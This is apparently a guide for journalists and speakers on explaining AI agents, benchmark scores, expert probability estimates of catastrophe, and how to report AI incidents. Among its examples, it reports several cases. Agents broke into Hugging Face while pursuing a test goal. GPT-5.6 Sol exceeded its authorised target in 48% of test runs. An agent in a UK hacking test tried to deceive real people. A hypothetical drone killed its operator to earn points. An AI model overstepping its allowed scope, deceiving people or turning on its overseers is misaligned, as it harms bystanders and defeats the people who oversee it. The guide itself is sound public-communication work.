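
> On 2 November 2026 we put 60 questions to the council's chatbot. It generates each reply one piece of text at a time, using council web pages that a search program finds for it. It correctly answered 38 of 40 questions about bin collections. The other 20 questions each contained a mistake, such as asking when a library would reopen when it had never closed. The chatbot answered 11 of these as if the mistake were true. We asked each question once, in English, and nobody helped the chatbot. It can't read or change anyone's benefit records. We will repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, and by May at the latest.

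Real models have this weakness too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe failing to question the premise of a request as a well-known problem with language models. They note that models that do very well on far more technical tests still get trick questions wrong.

The sentence about benefit records probably matters most to the worried residents. It describes the chatbot's access, which the council controls, so it can stay true even if a more capable model replaces the current one. To be sure it is true, the council has to ask the supplier exactly what permissions the chatbot's account has.

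An explanation of an agent also has to cover the software around the model, which developers call a harness or scaffold. Besides running the tools, the harness determines how much the model can still draw on from earlier steps. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents tried to write research papers, could become:

In summer 2026, researchers tested agents that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The model wrote instructions, and software called OpenClaw carried them out on a rented computer and returned the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical faults they met. But experts, who knew that AI had written the agents' papers, judged them not good enough for a leading AI conference. Companies have released stronger models since, so readers may want to look for a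 repeat of the test before relying on this result.

People who don't read research papers may prefer a more familiar example of success. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes an earlier experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. This required several steps besides writing code, such as signing the app. The agent used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and anyone who mentions both results should say so.

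### "Only autocomplete", "no goals" and "unplug it"

People who want to calm an audience often give a shorter explanation. The three below are all partly true, but they mislead people about current agents.

"It is only autocomplete" is a fair description of how a language model produces text, and it may help someone who imagines a hidden mind composing the replies. But it doesn't indicate how good the predictions are. Reliably predicting the next line of a correct proof is about as hard as finding the proof. After training a model to predict text, developers also reward it for results, such as code that passes a test, which makes successful answers more probable.

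People who picture autocomplete on a phone will badly underestimate the best models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In an agent, the predicted text may also be a command to delete a file. It would be more accurate to say, "An AI model generates text one piece at a time, and in an agent that text can include commands that other software carries out."

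"It has no goals" is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a chatbot makes plans when nobody is using it. A model computes nothing when nobody is running it, and nobody has shown that it wants anything. But an agent does work towards a goal that a person gave it, and the software that runs it may keep restarting it until it reaches that goal. Where the goal came from makes little difference to the people affected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

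OpenAI later built a test based on that incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The difference suggests that this behaviour is avoidable. But OpenAI sells Astra and designed the test, and a 0% result on these tasks doesn't show that Astra will stay within its limits on others. A speaker could say instead, "An AI system can keep pursuing the task we gave it in ways we didn't intend, but nobody has shown that it wants anything."

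**"We can unplug it"** is the most useful of the three, because people have stopped every known runaway agent, and someone who thinks today's AI is unstoppable should hear that. But "we" is misleading, because only some people can stop a given agent, and they may not know they need to. In July, Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents running, and OpenAI, which could, didn't yet know about the attack.

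For some models, no single company can shut down every copy. PYMNTS reported that the Chinese company Baidu had published a new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, and Baidu can't switch those copies off. That doesn't make the model dangerous, but it makes "we can unplug it" false. A better explanation would cover who can stop a particular system, how they would find out that they needed to, and what else would stop working if they did.

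### How quickly a limit can disappear

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games behind the scores of 0.50% and 62.7%, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems deal with unfamiliar problems. The games are turn-based and have no instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve all of them.

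When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. It would have been fair to say then that AI systems were hopeless at working out an unfamiliar game. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with a different harness. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a noticeable step change in what AI models can do.

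The foundation had also thought that even an AI system that solved the games might need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. Since the test's own designers expected this limit to last longer, communicators shouldn't promise an audience that any particular limit will last.

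The two scores also show why an explanation should give the test conditions. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden working between moves and condense long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting for how much working the model generates before it acts.

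| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Someone who says "the AI" scored 62.7% or 99.9% is describing a model and a harness together.

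TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large. Sol's score also depended partly on its harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores without any change to the model.

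This doesn't mean that Astra can do everything a person can. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of people's work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* warns that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can both overstate and understate what a system does in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and mark automatically. Anyone explaining the result to a frightened listener should mention both the rise and how narrow the test is.

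### What agents still couldn't do in 2026

Many forecasts of a takeover assume that AI systems will soon design better AI systems, which will design even better ones, until people can't keep up. Agents' skill at AI research is therefore more relevant to this fear than their skill at puzzle games.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two unpublished research papers that members of their team had written with other scientists. They used unpublished work so that an agent couldn't look up the findings. They gave an agent the main question from each paper and asked the original authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

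The agents handled the engineering well. They managed rented computers, searched the literature and ran their experiments without help, except that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix a bug in the harness and later gave them an extra day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents were much worse at deciding what was worth doing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons that human experts later gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

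Even people who study AI for a living can misjudge its limits. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators what would happen. Most correctly expected the papers to fail, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who co-authored the study, might have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are also well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the paper acknowledges that this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. To check whether the model or harness caused the agent's weaknesses, the team repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent found better data, but it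 showed most of the same weaknesses and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

OpenAI is much more optimistic about AI research but reports a similar limit. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) noted that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often as the year went on but still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. People also still decided which research to pursue.

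This finding doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, because an intervention could be a brief hint or a major correction. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the tasks had succeeded, and called its measurements preliminary. Still, the finding is useful because OpenAI wants to automate research, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much its agents depend on people.

The work that AI agents can't do may limit how much they can speed up a whole project. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a job. If agents do half of a research project a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the project takes 50.5% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505), so it goes almost twice as fast. The argument no longer holds if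 agents learn to do the other half too. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

Companies released stronger models before the end of the year. In November, according to PYMNTS, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of AI models. Kirgis and colleagues tested neither. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They planned to repeat the experiment with newer models. Until a retest appears, the evidence supports saying "the agents tested in summer 2026 couldn't do this", but not "AI can't do this".

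### Does understanding AI make people less afraid?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a paper on ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations with people. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging their words. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it might reply with a question about how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum argued that once someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that".

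Weizenbaum's own experience with ELIZA did not fully fit his claim that explaining a program dispels the wonder it inspires. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. She knew that it was only a program, though perhaps not in detail how it worked. Today's models are also much harder to explain, because a reader could follow every rule in ELIZA but nobody can do the same for the billions of numbers in a modern language model. And Weizenbaum was writing about wonder, but people can stop feeling wonder at a program and still fear it.

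In one study from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 1,000 people took a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI and then rated their feelings about it on seven-point scales. People who scored higher felt less awe and found AI less magical, as Weizenbaum would have expected. They were also less afraid of it and slightly less keen on AI products.

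The difference in fear was small. Fear was 0.09 points lower on average for each extra correct answer, so people who got five more questions right would score less than half a point lower. The statistics that Tully and colleagues report imply that test scores account for only about 1% of the variation in fear. Their measure also combined fears that AI would "turn against humans", make people obsolete, make them lose their humanity, or leave them unable to connect with one another. Only the first of these four is close to a fear of takeover.

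The same study casts doubt on whether listing what AI can't do will calm people. People who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and still feared it less. So their calm didn't come from a low opinion of its abilities, at least on the kinds of tasks Tully and colleagues asked about, such as driving a car or writing a news article.

The study also does not show that learning about AI reduces fear. In another of its samples, people who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on a test of history, biology, geography and literature, so the calmer people may have had more education. Frightened people could also avoid reading about AI and therefore know less about it.

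The same problem affects comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, most of whom took part in both. The table shows the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years.

| Use of AI in the past month | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
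|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% |
| Light (a few times at most) | 47% | 40% |
| Heavy (many times, or almost daily) | 34% | 29% |

In the summer survey, non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect a negative impact from AI. People who expect AI to do harm have a good reason not to use it, so this gap doesn't show that trying AI calms people down. That explanation also doesn't fit well with the spring survey, in which non-users and light users gave almost the same answer, or with the summer results by age. People aged 65 and over used AI least, yet only 30% expected a negative impact, compared with 42% of those aged 30 to 49, who used it most.

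Using AI also seems largely unrelated to some specific worries. Heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57% and 58%) and to privacy (69% and 68%). The survey included no question about takeover, and most of the summer interviews took place before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that familiarity reliably reassures people. The share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. People may overrate their own knowledge, and bad news could have outweighed any calming effect. But both figures would be unlikely to rise together if familiarity strongly reassured people.

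To measure the effect of teaching, researchers would have to choose at random who gets a lesson on how AI works, and ask everyone the same questions about takeover before and after. None of these three studies did that. The experiment by Hou and colleagues on human-like wording came closer, because people read several pages explaining AI. But it had no comparison group that read about something unrelated to AI, and the questions about loss of control changed between the two rounds, so it can't establish whether the explanations calmed anyone.

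Explaining how an AI system works is most likely to reduce a fear that rests on a mistake about how it works. Someone who thinks a chatbot is plotting between conversations may relax when they learn that the model computes nothing until somebody runs it. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of more capable agents isn't making that mistake, and may become more worried when they learn that nobody wrote the steps inside the model. A speaker who is asked how AI works should still explain it, and should expect to be asked next how likely experts think a disaster is.

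## Stating probabilities and expert disagreement

Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that AI will kill everyone, but researchers publish estimates, newspapers repeat them, and frightened people ask about them, so communicators need to be able to report them accurately. Because "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" sounds like a measurement, a communicator should make clear that such a figure is always somebody's judgement about a particular outcome.

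### Five details to give with any figure

1. Whose estimate is it? It may come from one researcher, a survey or a panel of forecasters.
2. What outcome does it cover? Some estimates are for human extinction. Others include permanent loss of power, or the death of a tenth of humanity.
3. By when? A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year.
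4. On what assumptions? An estimate may hold only if AI improves quickly, or if companies add no new safeguards.
5. How did the person reach it? Few of these figures come from a calculation.

The warnings of September 2026 show how much information is lost when these details are left out. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, supported him and gave an estimate, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

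Another figure, already a year old, came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) said he had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But what Amodei said, at an Axios event in September 2025, was that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That would include extinction, but it might also include a permanent dictatorship.

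| Detail | Hubinger | Amodei | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose estimate | His own | His own, from 2025 | Other people's, as he describes them |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | Things go "really, really badly" | AI "could kill us all" |
| Probability | More than 10% | 25% | None given |
| By when | September 2036 | "Next few decades", according to the institute | End of the decade |
| Assumptions | None in the quoted post | None in the quoted remark | None in the quoted post |
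| How reached | Not explained | Not explained | What colleagues told him |

Coxon's sentence is the easiest to misreport. Someone can believe that AI "could" kill everyone while still thinking it very unlikely, so the sentence doesn't show that AI developers expect to die by 2030.

The missing assumption matters most for Amodei, because he can influence how companies build AI. In September 2026 he called for slower development and independent evaluators. If his 25% assumed that companies would carry on as before, he should presumably give a lower figure for a future with those changes. An interviewer could ask him for both figures.

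The summary at the top of the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gets two details wrong. It attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", though Hubinger had spoken for himself, and it changes "within the next decade" to "this decade". If the decade ends with 2030, the same risk falls within a little over four years instead of ten, which more than doubles the risk per year. The article itself gives the correct deadline.

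The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance within a decade. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026), he said it didn't seem an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Leaving out the second remark makes him sound much surer than he was. His answer also isn't a second, independent estimate, because he was commenting on a figure already in the news.

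### Why a 10% risk of extinction isn't like a 10% chance of rain

Hubinger's figure describes how confident he is, because there are no earlier cases of people building superintelligence to count. Roughly, he finds extinction at least as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Weather forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against records. If a service forecasts a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. A surgeon who gives a 10% chance of complications can similarly count earlier patients.

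Doctors often turn percentages into counts, such as "one in ten patients", because people find counts easier to grasp. Doing this with an expert's estimate of extinction risk is a mistake, because "one in ten" suggests that the figure comes from counting cases. It is better to keep the percentage and add a phrase such as "in his judgement".

"P(doom)" is slang for "probability of doom". In his column *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters. Tetlock ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

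Forecasters can, however, be tested on smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. People will eventually learn which group was closest, though being right about an event that kills 50 people wouldn't prove that anyone can forecast extinction.

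### How 5% and 16% can both be right

The best-known figures come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by her team, reports 2023 survey responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who received this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

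Suppose ten researchers had answered as follows (the numbers are invented):

0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or 5%. The mean is the total divided by ten, or 16.8%. The person who answered 80% adds eight points to the mean. If that person had answered 10%, the mean would fall to 9.8% and the median would stay at 5%.

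The median therefore describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried ones are. Writing that "the average AI researcher sees a 16% risk" will mislead readers, because seven of the ten researchers in the invented list gave 10% or less. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* made the opposite mistake by calling the 5% a mean. A report with room for only one more number should give the spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

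The wording also affected the answers. Grace's team randomly assigned other researchers a question about "human inability to control" advanced AI causing the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than AI causing extinction in any way. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% is too sensitive to wording to support an argument.

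In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) discusses a far larger effect from another study, which first gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is a good defence of the survey's main finding, that many researchers don't think the risk is negligible, but it gives less support to the exact figure.

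Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace's evidence against this is fairly strong. The invitation didn't mention risk, and people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But that also means many of the answers came from people who knew little about the subject, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert at predicting disasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

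A self-selected audience can give very different answers. When Kestin and Soares asked people at their Harvard event nearly the same question, the median answer before anyone spoke was between 40% and 60%.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

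A small change in opinion can double the median, because people like round numbers and many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. If two of the ten invented researchers moved from 5% to 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise by only one point, to 17.8%. The real mean rose by about two points, so saying that researchers' fear had doubled could mislead readers.

The answers were also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but researchers, like voters, can take a danger seriously without ranking it first.

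Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel the narrower question of how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

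| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 10% in the bottom corner is not comparable to the 10% from AI Impacts, which had no deadline and no assumption about progress, or to Hubinger's 10%, which was for everyone dying within ten years. A journalist who wrote that "three separate sources agree on 10%" would quote each figure correctly but wrongly imply that they are estimates of the same thing.

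Chatbots also tend to give figures around 10%. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. He thinks the models are probably repeating published surveys and other human writing. A worried person who asks several chatbots may therefore conclude that experts agree on the figure and that several independent sources have confirmed it.

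### Trying to get forecasters to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that tested whether people would disagree less after hearing each other's arguments. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. They forecast alone at first and later in teams, and had reason both to be accurate and to persuade one another. At the end, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts still differed roughly tenfold, according to Kauk. Yet the most and least worried forecasters largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term developments.

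The institute tried again in 2023 with 22people chosen because they disagreed, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Neither side moved much after weeks of joint work. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They also looked for near-term events that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

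So part of the dispute is about timing, and a few more years of news may not settle it. A communicator who tells an audience that experts "will know more soon" is promising what two serious attempts failed to deliver.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts fear that if they admit how little they know, people will stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They showed people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but had very little effect on their trust in it or its source. Vague verbal warnings that the figure might be wrong reduced trust somewhat more. In a summary of the paper, AI Impacts concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers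 is fine, and that people should be less confident in an uncertain number anyway.

Unemployment figures, however, come from an established method and have fairly small errors, while a range from 0% to 70% reflects disagreement among experts. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, also in 2020, reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or good effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts more often had bad ones. A speaker may therefore lose some trust by reporting the dispute over AI. Hiding it would be riskier, since the audience can easily find Hubinger's post and a sceptic's reply to it.

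### Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather policymakers ignored these figures. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that the numbers "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification", because no validated model or method lies behind an estimate of extinction. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and they want the same scepticism for AI. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

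They are right about the method, but people who describe the risk without a number are still guessing. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the "very near term". His wording is as hard to interpret as "moderate risk" in an opinion poll. Grace adds that even poor estimates refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Governments also have to act on some guess about the risk, whether or not they write it down.

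For most audiences, quoting the figures with their five details is better than avoiding them. People have already heard "10%", and a speaker who won't discuss it leaves them with the number and no context. Speakers without forecasting experience shouldn't add their own estimate, though. When somebody wants a one-sentence answer, a good one is Bloomberg's, relayed in Greek by Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*: nobody knows, and it probably won't happen, but the odds are still worryingly high.

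A journalist's choice of sources matters as much as the numbers. A television debate between someone certain of extinction and someone certain of safety makes it look as if the field is split between two views that only minorities hold. Collections of insiders' estimates give too much weight to people who are worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes twelve interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, in which Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. The nonprofit that made the films admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Sceptics often give no figure, so lists of estimates omit them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions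 that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible but gives no percentage.

A fair paragraph starts with the broadest evidence, says how the opinions are distributed and labels individual estimates as individual. For a general audience in late 2026, it might read:

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk that AI will cause a global catastrophe, because nothing like it has happened before. Estimates are therefore judgements, and experts disagree widely. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,489 who answered, about half put the chance below 10%, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. In spring 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Their median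 estimate was 2% by 2050. Some people at AI companies are much more worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

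## Reporting an AI incident

Over four days in July 2026, AI agents in a British government hacking test went beyond their task, and one of them tried to deceive real people on the internet. The attempt failed, and the testers have found no real-world harm. A journalist could write a true headline from either of those sentences, but the first would frighten readers far more. An accurate report needs both, along with the conditions of the test and how often the behaviour occurred.

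### Seven questions before publishing

1. **Was it a test or real use?** It also matters whether the test could affect anyone outside it. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test, so "it was only a test" isn't reassuring by itself.
2. **Who set the goal?** Somebody gave the agent its task, and may also have written its personality or told it never to give up. If the harmful step wasn't part of those instructions, readers should know that too.
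3. **Which safeguards were off?** Testers often switch some off, so the answer shows how far the result applies to the product people have at home.
4. **How many runs were there?** A dramatic transcript may be the only one of its kind in 100,000 attempts, or one of many in 100.
5. **What harm followed?** An attempt is different from damage. If there was no damage, the reporter should find out what prevented it, because a technical barrier will probably work next time and luck may not.
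6. **Who checked it?** The best answer is somebody other than the company or person making the claim. Ten articles that all rely on the same speech have one source between them.
7. **What is still unknown?** Investigators usually have a list, and some of it belongs in the article.

A reporter who asks these questions will catch it when a company plays down a serious event and when a website exaggerates a trivial one. Three well-known false alarms show what happens when nobody asks them.

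### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

In June 2017, Facebook researchers published work on chatbots that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. The training gave the chatbots no reason to stick to English, and they drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up to keep them to English and carried on with the research. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) confirms that they did not make the change out of fear.

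The false version of the story developed as news outlets copied one another. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces it to an article published by the website Co.Design on 14 July. Co.Design asked in the headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, but correctly reported in the text that Facebook had chosen to make the chatbots use English. On 29 July the website Inquisitr reused the odd-sounding dialogue from Co.Design's article and compared the episode to *The Terminator*. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. By then, a routine adjustment was being reported as an emergency shutdown. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quotes the British newspaper *The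 Sun* asking "Are machines taking over?"

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and The Register published its rebuttal the next day. Facebook had said nothing when BOOM wrote its timeline. The correction came quickly but did not stop the claim from spreading. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) responded to new posts repeating it four years later.

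The later articles gave the wrong reason for the shutdown, which was a worse error than using the words "shut down". The journalist who wrote the Co.Design article told BOOM that the researchers had probably switched the chatbots off briefly to reprogram them. A reporter could have learned the real reason by asking Batra or reading the original article to the end.

### The drone that killed nobody, 2023

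The drone story appeared to have an excellent source. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) covered the talk for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". Their section on AI was headed "is Skynet here already?", after the machine villain of the *Terminator* films.

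A Twitter user posted the passage, and by 1 June the radio station 98.7 The River (2023) was repeating it on its website and crediting the tweet. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson said the passage described "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Navy Times, 2023). The society added a note the same day in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) acknowledges that it couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but the only known source for the story had withdrawn it.

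Asking how many times the simulation had run would probably have helped journalists discover that Hamilton was describing a thought experiment, which has no runs, software or date. Checking the quotation would not have helped, because they had quoted him accurately.

The correction reached readers more effectively than in 2017 because it came from the original source within about a day of the story going viral. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a corrected headline, but the page's web address still describes a drone "going rogue" and killing its operator. Hamilton also maintained that such an outcome was plausible and that nobody needed an experiment to see that. His claim was reasonable, because systems that earn points do find ways to get them that their makers didn't intend. That possibility would have made a good article, as long as the article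 didn't claim the incident had happened.

### Moltbook, 2026

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its users appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and called for a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point when machines are supposed to move beyond human control. Kahn quotes a normally sober science website's headline about a "total purge" of humanity.

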